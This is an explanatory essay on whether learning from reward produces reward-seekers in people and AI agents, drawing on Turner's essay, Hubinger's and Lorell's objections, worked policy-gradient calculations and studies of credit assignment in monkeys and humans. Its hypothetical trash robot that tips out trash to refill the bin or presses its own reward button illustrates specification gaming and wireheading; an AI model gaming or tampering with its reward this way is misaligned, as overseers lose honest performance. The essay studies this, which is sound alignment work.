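# Why learning from reward does not always produce reward-seekers, in people and in AI agents

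## Reward, reinforcement and the puzzle of the missing reward-seekers

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a signal, called the reward, that rates the results. Reinforcement is the change in the learner that follows a reward and makes whatever came before it more likely in similar situations. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots this way, and psychologists and neuroscientists use much the same ideas to explain how people and other animals acquire habits.

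People learn from reward, and cocaine and heroin deliver a great deal of it, yet most people do not organise their lives around the strongest pleasure available to them. They see friends, bring up children and go to work. Many have never tried heroin because they expect to like it too much. This is puzzling if reward strengthens whatever produces it. A learner who aims directly at reward should collect more of it than one who aims at something else and gets reward along the way, so with enough practice, aiming at reward should replace other aims.

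Addiction shows that people do sometimes pursue reward directly, so the puzzle is why they usually don't. The same puzzle arises for AI systems, because a system that learns from reward might come to pursue the reward signal itself and tamper with it if given the chance.

### An agent that puts away trash

Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gives a simple example in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A human trains an AI agent by pressing a button whenever the agent puts trash in a trash can. The button press is the reward. Suppose the agent is a robot with a camera and an arm.

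In the notation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the robot has an internal state z, which sums up what it has observed so far, and a policy π, a learned rule for choosing actions. The policy takes the state and returns an action, a = π(z; θ), where θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. The room then changes, the camera supplies a new observation, and the robot updates its state.

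Most tasks take many steps, so the relevant quantity is the return, which is the current reward plus all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, the discount factor γ is 0.99, so an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84. A robot therefore scores slightly higher by taking the shorter route to the trash can.

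Murphy states the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. This is a fine statement of the engineer's problem, but it assumes the point in dispute if it is read as a description of what the trained robot seeks, which is how Turner thinks many experts read it. In the equations, the policy computes an action from the state, while a separate learning algorithm uses the state, the action and the reward to update the policy's parameters, θ. The button press therefore changes how the robot will act next time, but it is not an input to the computation that moves the arm unless a designer also feeds the reward to the robot as an observation.

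### Two ways of learning from the button

Methods fall into two main families, value-based and policy-based, a division that *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses.

A value-based robot estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation, and it mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it finds a can on the floor and can either bin it (reward 1) or drive past (reward 0). Both estimates start at 0, and after each try the estimate for the chosen action moves a tenth of the way towards the reward received. Binning the can three times raises that estimate to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, while the estimate for driving past stays at 0, so the robot comes to prefer binning. In longer tasks, the estimates for later situations are used to update those for earlier ones, so even holding a can with the bin in view acquires a value.

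A policy-based robot can do without such estimates, because its training adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. Policy gradient is a family of algorithms that raise the probability of actions that earned more than the baseline. The baseline is the expected reward, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward received before it updates the learner. For REINFORCE, a classic algorithm of this family, the formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) amounts to:

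change in θ ∝ (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

Here R is the return, b is the baseline, s is the situation, and the last factor is the direction of change in θ that raises the probability of action a. The action becomes more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below it.

If the robot starts with a 50% chance of each action, its expected reward is 0.5, which serves as the baseline. In the simplest version, each action has a score, and the gap between the two scores determines the probabilities. Binning the can earns 0.5 more than the baseline, so with a step size of 1 the gap widens by 0.5 in favour of binning, and the probability of binning rises to about 62%. Driving past earns 0.5 less than the baseline, which also widens the gap by 0.5 in favour of binning. Without the baseline, binning the can would widen the gap by 1, and driving past would leave it unchanged. The average change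 is 0.5 with or without the baseline, so the baseline reduces the variance of the update without biasing it.

Once the robot bins nearly every can, the baseline, its expected reward, is close to 1, so another button press hardly changes the policy. Learning then puts very little pressure on the robot's reasons for binning cans. A way of earning much more than 1 would restore that pressure, but only after the robot had tried it.

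A value-based learner forecasts the reward for each action and picks the highest, so it comes fairly close to seeking reward by design, even if its forecasts concern cans and bins and give no special weight to a button it has never pressed. Policy gradient methods, by contrast, don't require the policy to forecast reward at all. In a 2023 note, Turner limited the scope of his essay to "model-free" policy gradient methods, which do not plan ahead with a model of the environment. He expects its main lessons to carry over to other set-ups, but he also thinks the choice of algorithm could substantially affect which values an agent acquires.

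People also choose actions in a more complex way than the two-action robot does. A person who goes out for pizza is following a strategy such as "see friends" or "take drugs", which is a high-level way of choosing actions. The strategy usually serves a motive, a cognitive pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result, such as a friend's company, a full stomach, or reward itself. Credit assignment is the process that determines which earlier actions and thoughts a reward strengthens. Researchers disagree about whether reward strengthens the high-level goal or mainly the thoughts closest to the act.

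### Four things that go under one name

An agent can receive a lot of reward without caring about reward. The robot that bins a hundred cans a day receives plenty, whether it wants clean floors, the clang of the can or the press of the reward button. Its high reward therefore doesn't show which of these it wants.

Specification gaming is earning reward through an unintended solution without tampering with the reward mechanism. If the human presses the button for every deposit, the robot can repeatedly tip the trash out and put it back in. Wireheading is obtaining reward by acting directly on the reward mechanism instead of doing what it was meant to reward, as when the robot presses the button itself. The term alludes to experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes.

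An agent seeks reward when it chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A reward-seeking robot can still behave well. If the button is out of reach and the human checks the floor carefully, the robot cleans the floor. Wireheading can also happen without reward-seeking. If a robot bumped into the button by accident, reinforcement would make the bump more likely, and a habit could form without the robot ever expecting reward.

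People often use "reward hacking" for both gaming and wireheading, which can lead them to mistake a gamed test for proof that a system wants reward. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists wireheading and misspecified reward functions separately among the reasons critics call reinforcement learning unsafe. The two problems also need different remedies. Rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead of for deposits would stop it from refilling its bin, but not from pressing a reward button within its reach. Locking the button in a cupboard would keep the robot from pressing it, but the robot could still refill its bin.

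The location of the reward mechanism is not always obvious. In the standard formalism, the environment sends the reward to the agent, as the human with the button does. In Murphy's broader picture, the agent computes the reward internally by comparing its state with a goal. People are closer to the second arrangement, because the machinery that produces their reward is in the brain, where drugs can act on it.

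### Turner's behavioural test

Motives are hard to observe, so Turner defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices. Such an agent gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the robot were a reward optimizer, it would prefer a button press with the trash still on the floor to trash in the can with no press. In Turner's human example, a reward optimizer would prefer receiving reward without eating pizza to eating pizza without receiving reward. The agent doesn't have to represent reward explicitly or search for ways of getting it.

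This makes the test usable on systems whose inner workings nobody can read, but it also means the test reveals little about why they choose as they do. The robot with the accidental button habit would pass. A robot that wanted reward today only as a means to some other end tomorrow might also pass. Failing the test doesn't show that an agent is indifferent to reward, since it may care about reward somewhat but care about the task more. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have secondary, weaker values around reward, and denies only that reward will be their primary motive.

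He also offers a thought experiment in which people choose between pizza without any pleasure from eating it and the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. That seems plausible, and it is a reason not to overstate the puzzle, since people do care about how things feel, even if they seldom organize their lives around it.

### Reward, pleasure and fitness

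Reward, in the technical sense, is whatever signal a learning process uses to change future behaviour, so the button press is reward for the robot whether or not the robot feels anything. The pizza choice concerns pleasure, which is different from reward in this sense.

By the 1980s researchers knew that mesolimbic dopamine projections, nerve fibres that carry dopamine from the midbrain to regions further forward, were a chief mechanism of reward in the brain. The dominant theory was that dopamine produced pleasure, and Robinson and Berridge believed it too, as they recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. But the theory fitted addiction badly. Drugs can sensitise the dopamine system, making it react more strongly. If dopamine caused pleasure, sensitised users should enjoy their drugs more and might need less of them, but nobody thought this was true of addicts.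 Experiments on how animals react to tastes then began to change Robinson and Berridge's minds.

Their later view separates "wanting" from "liking". "Wanting" is an urge that reward cues trigger, and it depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine. "Liking" is the pleasure itself. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson as saying that it depends on "smaller and fragile neural systems", and it does not require dopamine. Not everyone accepts such a sharp split. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory, in which a single specification of a reward explains both the work an animal does to get it and the emotion when it arrives. He considers this economical because genes then have to specify each goal only once.

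The puzzle remains whoever is right, but how it should be stated depends on who is. If wanting and liking can differ, how pleasurable a drug is may not match how strongly it reinforces. The fact that people pass up the most pleasurable drug on offer is then only indirect evidence that they pass up the strongest reward. Many neuroscientists also think short bursts of dopamine activity track the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, much as policy gradient subtracts a baseline. If so, a person may learn very little from a pleasure they fully expected.

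Reward is also distinct from evolutionary fitness. Steve Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that learning within a lifetime builds human intelligence from scratch, while evolution supplied the learning algorithms and the reward functions. Evolution acts on genes over generations, whereas the reward signal acts on one brain over seconds and can fire for a sweetener that has no calories. A couple's use of contraception shows that they are not maximising their offspring, but it does not rule out that they are single-mindedly chasing reward. The puzzle here concerns the reward signal within a lifetime.

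### The argument that reward-seekers should win

The argument for expecting reward-seekers is based on selection. Learning favours whichever strategy earns the most reward, and a capable strategy that aims at reward itself can do whatever earns the most in each situation, even when that differs from doing the task. It should therefore earn at least as much as any other strategy, and with enough training it should come to control the learner's behaviour. Turner rejects this last step, arguing that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward.

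The argument could fail in several places. Reward may mostly reinforce the thoughts that were active when it arrived, and those tend to be about friends, pizza or trash. Feedback may reach some strategies less reliably than others, so that a strategy that earns more reward is reinforced less. The learner may never try the option that yields the most reward, either because it doesn't know about that option or because it foresees how that option would change it. Or other motives may already be common when learning starts, and may earn almost as much reward as reward-seeking, leaving little pressure for reward-seeking to overtake them. Unreliable feedback and untried options look like faults that a better learning process would fix, which is why some researchers expect more capable systems to seek reward.

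## How credit reaches thoughts, and whether it reaches goals

One explanation for why reward-seekers are rare is that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and those thoughts are mostly about things other than reward. Turner gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens many of the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include the thoughts that it will be fun to see friends and that the pizza shop is close by, as well as routines for getting out a wallet at the till, lifting a slice and biting into it. New thoughts can also form, such as that pizza isn't worth buying on a nearly full stomach.

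Turner then supposes that the person had been thinking that this pizza would be very rewarding, or that eating it would activate their reward circuitry. Those thoughts also helped cause the bite, so credit assignment strengthens them, and the person will act for the sake of reward a little more often. Turner expects enough such updates to lead to reward-seeking and eventually to wireheading. Even then, the effect is somewhat diluted, because the person was also thinking about where the shop was and when to go in, and those thoughts receive part of the credit.

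The same goes for the trash robot. While it drives towards a can, its network is presumably processing information about cans and bins, so the button press strengthens the routines for spotting and grabbing cans. The robot may later work out that the button causes these updates. Turner argues that this knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, since its past rewards strengthened decisions about trash.

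Thoughts about reward are harder to tell apart from other thoughts than the pizza example suggests. "It will be fun to see my friends" is already a prediction of how the evening will feel. Someone who thinks this may want to see the friends or to have fun, and the bite of pizza strengthens the thought either way. So the example shows that reward can strengthen many thoughts that aren't about reward, but not that people seldom think about reward.

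Which thoughts get credit also depends on the concepts the learner already has. Turner suggests that someone who already runs from wolves and then gets a fright from a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general. A sceptic might ask why a robot early in training wouldn't think "if putting trash away leads to reward, put it away", and have that thought strengthened. Turner replied in 2022 that one could just as well ask why a robot in a blue room wouldn't come to care about blue walls.

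This reply works for a robot that never leaves the room. If the robot cleans many rooms, the blue wall stops accompanying reward, but an accurate expectation of reward still does. Turner grants something similar about agents trained on a broad mix of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Thoughts about reward could receive credit in all of these tasks, while thoughts about mazes receive it only in mazes. He has also since accepted that language models can already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

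### A thought that was present but idle

Turner's essay originally made the stronger claim that agents that don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, because credit assignment has no reward-related computation to strengthen. He later withdrew this. In the revised version, he says a person may predict that pizza will be rewarding without acting on the prediction, and credit assignment may then link the prediction to eating, which creates a new motive. He describes this as only one direction learning could take. He still thinks the most direct route to reward-seeking starts from an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

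A small calculation with the trash robot shows why the revision was needed. Let x₁ be 1 when a can is in view and x₂ be 1 when the robot predicts a button press, with both at 0 otherwise. Each signal has a weight, and together they set the gap between the score for binning the can and the score for driving past:

gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 0, so neither signal has any influence and the robot bins the can with probability p = 0.5. It happens to bin the can and receives a reward R of 1 against a baseline b of 0.5. With a step size of 1, a policy gradient changes each weight by

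change in wᵢ = (R − b) · (1 − p) · xᵢ

If both signals are on, each weight rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The gap again widens by 0.5, which raises the probability of binning to about 62%. Half of that increase now comes from the prediction of a button press, even though the prediction had no influence on the original choice. If the robot makes no such prediction, x₂ is 0 and its weight doesn't change.

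So a thought about reward has to be present to receive credit, but it doesn't have to have caused the agent's behavior. An agent could learn to predict reward in some other way, and those predictions would then receive some of the credit. This weakens Turner's argument from a claim of impossibility to one of likelihood, which is how he now presents it. In this example, training can't separate the two signals as long as they always occur together. They differ only when the robot predicts a press with no can in sight.

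### Hubinger's objection

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the discussion of Turner's essay. He thought Turner was assuming that credit assignment in the human brain is too poor to trace an action back to the high-level goals that produced it, so only thoughts directly related to the action get credit. Hubinger found this plausible for humans but guessed that it would not hold for advanced AI systems. Turner replied that he didn't intend to assume this and asked Hubinger for a mechanistic account of how better credit assignment would work.

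Turner's denial is consistent with his own example. One of the thoughts that gets credit for the bite is the thought of seeing friends, which is the goal of the whole evening. So credit reaches a goal in his account, but in this case the goal isn't reward.

David Lorell, another participant in the discussion, tried to supply the mechanism Turner had asked for, though he noted that Hubinger had not endorsed it. In his reconstruction, an agent has several learned strategies with varying influence over its behaviour. A strategy determines which tactics the agent uses, and a tactic determines which actions it takes in the circumstances. "See friends" is a strategy, "text a friend and suggest the pizza place" is a tactic, and typing the message is an action. When an action earns reward, good credit assignment passes credit back through the tactic to the strategy behind it. Strategies that lead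 to better-rewarded actions gain influence at the expense of the others. A strategy of pursuing reward directly could conceivably do best.

Lorell describes two ways people might depart from this picture. Reward might never reach strategies, in which case some other process forms them and reward only hones the tactics. Or reward might reach some strategies more reliably than others, which is the idea behind his numerical model of drugs and friendship.

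What a person does after enjoying pizza with friends would depend on how far the credit reached. If it stopped at tactics, they would get better at finding good pizza and might happily eat it alone. If it reached the strategy, they would also become more likely to go bowling with those friends, even without pizza.

### How far credit travels in a policy gradient

A reward can reinforce the wrong action, or the right action but the wrong part of the thinking behind it. Hubinger's objection concerns the second error, which modern training methods handle surprisingly well.

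The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* treats credit assignment as the general problem of turning feedback into a better strategy, and describes an early attempt to solve it. In the 1970s, John Holland began work on learning systems made of many small rules. Under a scheme called the bucket brigade, rules that produced good outputs received credit and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. But rules that contributed nothing could accumulate credit by activating useful ones. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, assigns credit correctly. It works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have changed the probability of the chosen action.

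A policy gradient uses this calculation to update every parameter that influenced the action, however many steps of computation lay in between. If some of those parameters encode a goal, it updates them too.

Policy gradients assign credit much more crudely. In the basic version, a reward strengthens all the actions that came before it. If the robot drives in a circle and then bins a can, the reward strengthens the circling too. This works because useless actions precede low rewards about as often as high ones, so the errors cancel out over many trials. The learner therefore has to meet similar situations many times, which a robot can do by binning thousands of cans, but most people choose a career only once or twice.

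How much credit a strategy receives can be worked out for a simple version of Lorell's agent. Suppose the probability of each action is an average over the agent's strategies, weighted by how likely each strategy k is to be in force, P(k). If each strategy has a score that sets this probability, a policy gradient changes the score as follows:

change in score of k ∝ (R − b) · [P(k | a) − P(k)]

P(k | a) is the probability that the agent was following strategy k, given that it took action a. Suppose a person is equally likely to follow "see friends" or "stay in" on a free evening. They have a 90% chance of texting a friend at six o'clock under "see friends" and a 10% chance under "stay in". If they send a text, the probability that they were following "see friends" is 0.9, so that strategy receives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 of the evening's reward above the baseline. Chewing is equally likely under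 both strategies, so it passes no credit to either. A strategy gets credit through the actions it made more likely, which may not include the bite of pizza itself.

Real networks have parameters, not a list of strategies, and nothing labels some of those parameters as a goal. The parameters that steer the robot towards the bin may also steer it around furniture, and an update moves them all in whatever direction would have made the successful action more likely. The result could be a stronger goal, a better grip on the can, or some of each. Hubinger therefore has good reason to expect credit to reach beyond the immediate action in AI systems, but it is much less clear that the credit would strengthen anything as well-defined as a goal.

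### Misplaced credit in people and monkeys

The idea that reward might strengthen behaviour without becoming its aim is old. Edward Thorndike's law of effect (reproduced in Classics in the History of Psychology) holds that a response becomes more firmly connected to a situation when satisfaction accompanies or closely follows it. Hearst (1999) points out in *After the Puzzle Boxes* that, for Thorndike, the satisfaction was not part of what the animal learned. It strengthened the link between situation and response, and the animal came to feel like making the response without expecting anything from it.

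The law refers to whatever closely follows a response, whether or not the response caused it. In 1933 Thorndike reported an experiment that seemed to show that reward also strengthens responses near the rewarded one. People heard a long list of words and answered each with a number from 1 to 10. The experimenter arbitrarily called one answer right, say the fifth, and the answers around it wrong. Later, people repeated a wrong answer more often the closer it had been to the right one in the list, whether before or after it. Thorndike called this the spread of effect and considered it the most significant finding of his career.

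According to Hearst, later work supports a spread to the wrong answers immediately after the right one, but not to those before it. The usual explanation is that people generalise between neighbouring positions in the list, though Thorndike believed he could rule that out. If the usual explanation is right, the experiment is rather weak evidence that reward itself spreads from one answer to the next.

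Better evidence comes from Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*. They tested six macaques, three of which had surgery to remove part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. In each session, a monkey chose repeatedly among three new images on a touchscreen, each with its own chance of delivering a reward. In the main experiments, a session lasted 300 trials. The chances drifted during the session, and a different image became the best choice about halfway through.

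Before surgery, all six monkeys found the best image and switched when the best image changed. After surgery, the three with lesions still did about as well as the others in the first half, but they failed to settle on the new best image in the second. They switched between images 1.6 to 4.7 times as often as before surgery, depending on the schedule, so they weren't failing because they kept repeating their old choice.

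Walton and colleagues traced the problem to credit assignment. When a healthy monkey had chosen image A many times and then tried B, a reward for B made it more likely to choose B again. In a monkey with a lesion, the same reward made it less likely to choose B again and more likely to go back to A, and this effect was stronger after longer runs of A. Reward also spread forward in time, so a reward for A made the monkey more likely to stick with the B it chose next. The monkeys did not become more likely to choose the third image, C, which shows that they weren't just choosing at random.

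This also explains why the monkeys did well in the first half. When an animal mostly chooses one image, crediting its recent choices in general works nearly as well as crediting the right one. Sessions where the chances of reward never changed provided further evidence. In those sessions, the lesioned monkeys learned more slowly only when rewards were scarce, and they caught up by the second half.

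Only three animals had lesions, and the statistical support is uneven. The key comparison for the backward spread is right at the conventional threshold (p = 0.050), while the one for the forward spread is clearer (p = 0.012). The exact location of the critical region is also in doubt. Walton and colleagues focused their lesions on areas 11 and 13, whereas a later review, *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, places it further to the side, in area 47/12o. The review describes the same behaviour, in which animals without a working region of this kind repeat whatever they chose while rewards in general were high.

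The healthy monkeys also misplaced some credit, although this effect was much smaller than that of precise learning. In *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning* (2015), Chau, Sallet and colleagues scanned macaques' brains and found signs of both processes. Activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether an animal would sensibly stay with its choice or shift, while signals in the amygdala reflected irrelevant rewards.

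Healthy people show the same mixture. Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, showed 30 people shapes that crossed a screen one at a time, each in 1.5 seconds. Participants could select a shape for a small cost, and if the choice won, the reward came three seconds later, often after they had made another choice. Other rewards, shown in a different colour, arrived at random, and the researchers told participants to ignore them.

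People mostly credited the right choice. A reward strongly increased later selection of the shape they had chosen about three seconds earlier, an effect more than 14 times its standard error. But a reward also made them more likely to select shapes they had chosen in the last second and a half, although they knew those choices couldn't have caused it. These effects were 3 to 4.4 times their standard errors. People also gave some credit to whichever shape they had chosen often over the past 30 trials, even when a different shape had earned the reward.

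In a second experiment, Jocham and colleagues kept the actual reward rule the same but varied what they told participants about it. They said that a reward was for the current choice, for a choice one or two trials earlier, or for some recent choice participants couldn't identify. People assigned credit according to what they had been told, which is evidence against the idea that they can only credit whatever came last. If people can credit a choice two trials back because they believe it was responsible, they could presumably credit a goal for the same reason.

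These experiments, however, all test which choice gets the credit, not whether credit reaches the motive behind it. *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions* (Spiering, Trier and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer, because its participants had to infer causes they couldn't see. Sixty-seven people played simple games alongside a fictional partner and received a single score that combined both players' performances. They tracked the score well but were less accurate about their own skill, their partner's skill and how much control they had.

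The participants also found a way to improve when the cause of the score was unclear. In about 20% to 29% of those rounds, they deliberately played terribly to remove their own contribution from the score. They did this in only 2% to 4% of rounds when they played alone. Similarly, someone unsure whether they enjoy the pizza or the company could eat alone one evening. But this is deliberate reasoning about causes, which may work differently from how reward strengthens a habit.

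Hubinger's suggestion that human credit assignment does not reach goals therefore has little direct support. People misplace credit, but the errors in these experiments favour recent and frequent choices. If strategies work the same way, some of the credit for a new, highly rewarding strategy would go to old habits, much as rewarding B led the lesioned monkeys to choose A again. That would slow the growth of reward-seeking in someone who had just discovered it. This is a guess, since the experiments used images on screens, and the effect is small in healthy brains.

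### What a goal has to earn

Suppose that credit assignment were perfect and always reached the goal behind an action. Reward-seeking would still need an advantage. For an agent with several strategies, the average push that a policy gradient gives to strategy k is

average push on k ∝ P(k) · (Qₖ − V)

Here Qₖ is the average reward the agent earns when it follows strategy k, and V is its average reward over all its strategies. Suppose the trash robot has two equally likely strategies, one aimed at a clean floor and the other at button presses. The robot can't reach the button, and it can get a press only by binning a can. Both strategies bin 100 cans a day and earn 100 presses, so V is also 100 and the average push on each strategy is zero, however accurately credit is assigned.

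Now suppose that press-seeking comes to include tipping out the bin and refilling it, and earns 110 presses a day. V rises to 105, and the average push is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 towards press-seeking and the same amount away from cleaning. Credit assignment that reaches goals would now favour the reward-seeker because press-seeking earns more, and it would favour cleaning if cleaning earned more.

Hubinger's argument therefore needs the premise that aiming at reward gets more reward than aiming at other things. Lorell leaves this open in his reconstruction, allowing that strategies aimed at reward might often fail to produce the most rewarding actions, or that a learner might not find such strategies. Without the premise, better credit assignment strengthens whichever motive actually led to the reward. For example, a person whose evenings go well because of their friends would learn more reliably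 to seek out friends.

This also weakens the contrast Hubinger draws between humans and AI systems. The post *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* argues that we don't need a special human algorithm to explain why people care about things in the world, because the same factors determine whether people and reinforcement learning agents wirehead. That seems right for credit assignment. An artificial agent with excellent credit assignment could still not become a reward-seeker if its other motives earned just as much reward.

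Heroin is a harder case, because a dose may well bring more reward than an evening with friends. If it does, and the strategy of taking drugs gets full credit for that reward, reinforcement should favour the drug in anyone who tries it. The content of people's thoughts can help explain why they don't seek out the drug, but not why reinforcement wouldn't favour it once they had tried it.

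## A model in which drug-taking is credited less reliably than friendship

Lorell's model suggests why reinforcement might not favour a drug even in someone who has tried and liked it. In the model, a person learns from how physically good each day feels, and one of two strategies controls their behaviour each day. Under WIRE, named after wireheading, the person takes the most enjoyable drug available and gets Xw units of pleasure a day. Under SOCIAL, the person takes no drugs, texts a favourite friend and gets Xs units. Once a day, credit assignment is supposed to credit the day's pleasure, unit for unit, to the strategy that produced it.

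The credit doesn't always arrive, though. Lorell supposes that the brain has good wiring for learning from social behaviour, so SOCIAL gets its credit every day. Thoughts like "eat this" have poor wiring, so WIRE gets its credit only some of the time. The chance that an earned reward reaches the strategy that earned it is the credit rate, p. On average WIRE collects p times Xw a day, and reinforcement favours friendship when

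p · Xw < Xs

Suppose the drug yields 30 units a day, the friend yields 10, and p is 0.2. Over 30 days in control, WIRE produces 900 units of pleasure but receives credit for only 180. SOCIAL produces 300 units in 30 days and receives credit for all of them, so it wins even though the drug feels three times as good. For WIRE to win, the drug would have to yield more than 50 units a day, or the friend fewer than 6. Lorell thinks WIRE would win if the drug were heroin or the friends weren't fulfilling enough. His model therefore explains why people might pass up moderately enjoyable drugs, but it doesn't make the case of heroin any easier to explain.

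If p is 1, the protection disappears, and a drug that yields 11 units a day outscores a friend who yields 10, by 330 to 300 over 30 days. Lorell thought Hubinger had roughly this case in mind for advanced AI systems, which would have no faulty wiring by default, though Hubinger had not endorsed the comment. Lorell also calls the illustration totally made up. He gives no values for p, Xw or Xs, so the numbers here only show how the model works.

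Luck affects which strategy gets more credit, especially early on. After five days of each strategy, SOCIAL has 50 units of credit, and WIRE is ahead if at least two of its five days received credit. The chance of this is about 26%. After 30 days of each, the chance that WIRE is ahead falls to under 3%. Two people with identical brains and identical friends could therefore learn opposite lessons from their first week with a drug.

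### What happens when a signal goes missing

Lorell's imaginary person keeps a running total of credit. Many learning systems work differently, and he doesn't consider them. The calculations below are not his, but they use his numbers, and they suggest that his result depends heavily on how a lost signal affects the learner.

A value-based learner updates its estimate V of each strategy's yield as the trash robot did, by moving it part of the way towards each reward R:

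V ← V + η(R − V)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Suppose first that the learner makes no update on a day when the signal goes missing. Its estimates then move only towards the real rewards, so they settle at 30 for WIRE and 10 for SOCIAL, and the learner comes to prefer the drug. Lost signals delay this preference but do not prevent it. If η is 0.1 and the estimates start at 0, the estimate for WIRE passes 10 after four credited days, which takes four days of drug use if every signal arrives and 20 on average if one in five does.

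Now suppose that a lost signal counts as a reward of zero. The estimate for WIRE averages four zeros with every reward of 30, so it hovers around 6, while the estimate for SOCIAL settles at 10. Lorell's conclusion holds for this learner, however long it trains.

The trash robot could have either fault. If the wire from the reward button is loose, some presses don't reach the robot. It treats those episodes as unrewarded and learns to undervalue binning cans. If the training log loses whole episodes, the robot has fewer examples to learn from, but those are accurate.

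It is less clear which fault a human brain would have. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reviews the evidence that dopamine neurons track prediction error, the gap between received and expected reward. These neurons fire in a burst after an unexpected reward, change little after a fully expected one, and fire less than normal when an expected reward is missing. If the drug's pleasure never reached these neurons, they would presumably react as they do to a missing reward, and the drug's reward would be counted as zero. If the neurons fired but their signal failed to reach the strategy responsible, that strategy would not change. Lorell writes that a lost signal fails to trigger credit assignment, which sounds more like the second fault. In a value-based learner, that fault only causes delay.

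The same question arises for a policy gradient. For a learner with two options that makes no update when a signal goes missing, the average push is

average push towards WIRE ∝ P(WIRE) · P(SOCIAL) · [p(Xw − b) − (Xs − b)]

Without a baseline (b = 0), the part in square brackets is 6 − 10 = −4, and SOCIAL gains, as in Lorell's version. But if the person chooses each strategy half the time and has come to expect their average reward of 20 units, the part in brackets is 0.2 × 10 − (−10) = 12, and WIRE gains.

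At that baseline, an evening with a friend is less rewarding than the learner expects. The learner registers this disappointment every time, because social feedback always gets through, but it registers the pleasant surprise of the drug only one time in five. As a result, the reliable feedback that was supposed to protect friendship now works against it.

WIRE and SOCIAL are in balance when the baseline, b, is 5. Any higher baseline favours the drug, and an average of the two rewards is always higher because it lies between 10 and 30. The baseline biases learning here because the learner subtracts it after every social day but after only a fifth of drug days. If the learner treated lost signals as zeros and updated every day, the baseline would cancel out as usual and SOCIAL would win.

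So Lorell's result holds only if the learner mistakes a lost signal for a day with no value, or adds up credit while barely comparing it with an expectation. This makes the model rather fragile as an account of people, since evidence on dopamine suggests that brains do compare rewards with expectations.

A delay can still matter a lot in practice. Someone who takes the drug one day in 20 would need about 400 days to reach 20 days of use, and their life could change a lot in that time. A value-based learner that always picks the option with the higher estimate might never learn the drug's value. If it tries the drug once and the signal goes missing, it still rates the drug at 0. After one evening with a friend, it rates SOCIAL higher and never tries the drug again.

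### Is feedback about other people more reliable?

Lorell offers no evidence for his assumption about wiring. "Eat this" is a strange example of a thought with a poor feedback channel, because animals learn about food easily. Drugs are a somewhat better example. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, recorded from dopamine neurons in rats that received either sucrose by mouth or remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid, into a vein. The neurons responded to sucrose within a second. In the example they show, the effect of remifentanil began about ten seconds after the infusion, and in general it built up and faded over tens of seconds. When a signal is this slow and spread out, credit for it could easily go to the wrong thoughts.

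An earlier rat experiment makes this less convincing. In *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections*, Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011) gave rats cocaine injections lasting either 5 or 90 seconds, each paired with a visual cue. They then let the rats press a lever that produced only the cue. After 24 sessions with the drug, both groups pressed that lever more than an inactive one, and the cue had become about equally rewarding to both, so slower delivery did not prevent the cue from being credited.

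*Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment* (Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall, 2023) provides the most relevant comparison for people. Twenty-eight people played a trust game with four partners, and an equivalent game with four slot machines, while their brains were scanned. In each round they chose how much of $10 to invest with one partner or machine. The investment quadrupled, and the partner or machine returned between nothing and half of the total, so a player could lose the whole investment or as much as double it. One partner always returned more than the player had invested, one always returned less, and the other two returned roughly the same amount. The slot machines had the same four payout patterns.

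People learned better about partners than about machines. They invested an average of $7.12 with the generous partner and $6.43 with the generous machine, although the best choice in both cases was the full $10. They invested $1.71 with the stingy partner and $2.71 with the stingy machine, when the best choice was nothing. A recent payout from one machine also shifted their investments in the other machines in the same direction, which it shouldn't have done. Payouts from partners did not have this effect and, if anything, had the opposite one.

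To measure this, Lamba and colleagues fitted a learning rule in which a share c of each prediction error goes to the partner or machine that produced it, and the remaining 1 − c is spread over the other three. On average, c was 0.74 for partners and 0.54 for machines (p = 0.002), so each of the other three received about 9% of the error with partners and about 15% with machines.

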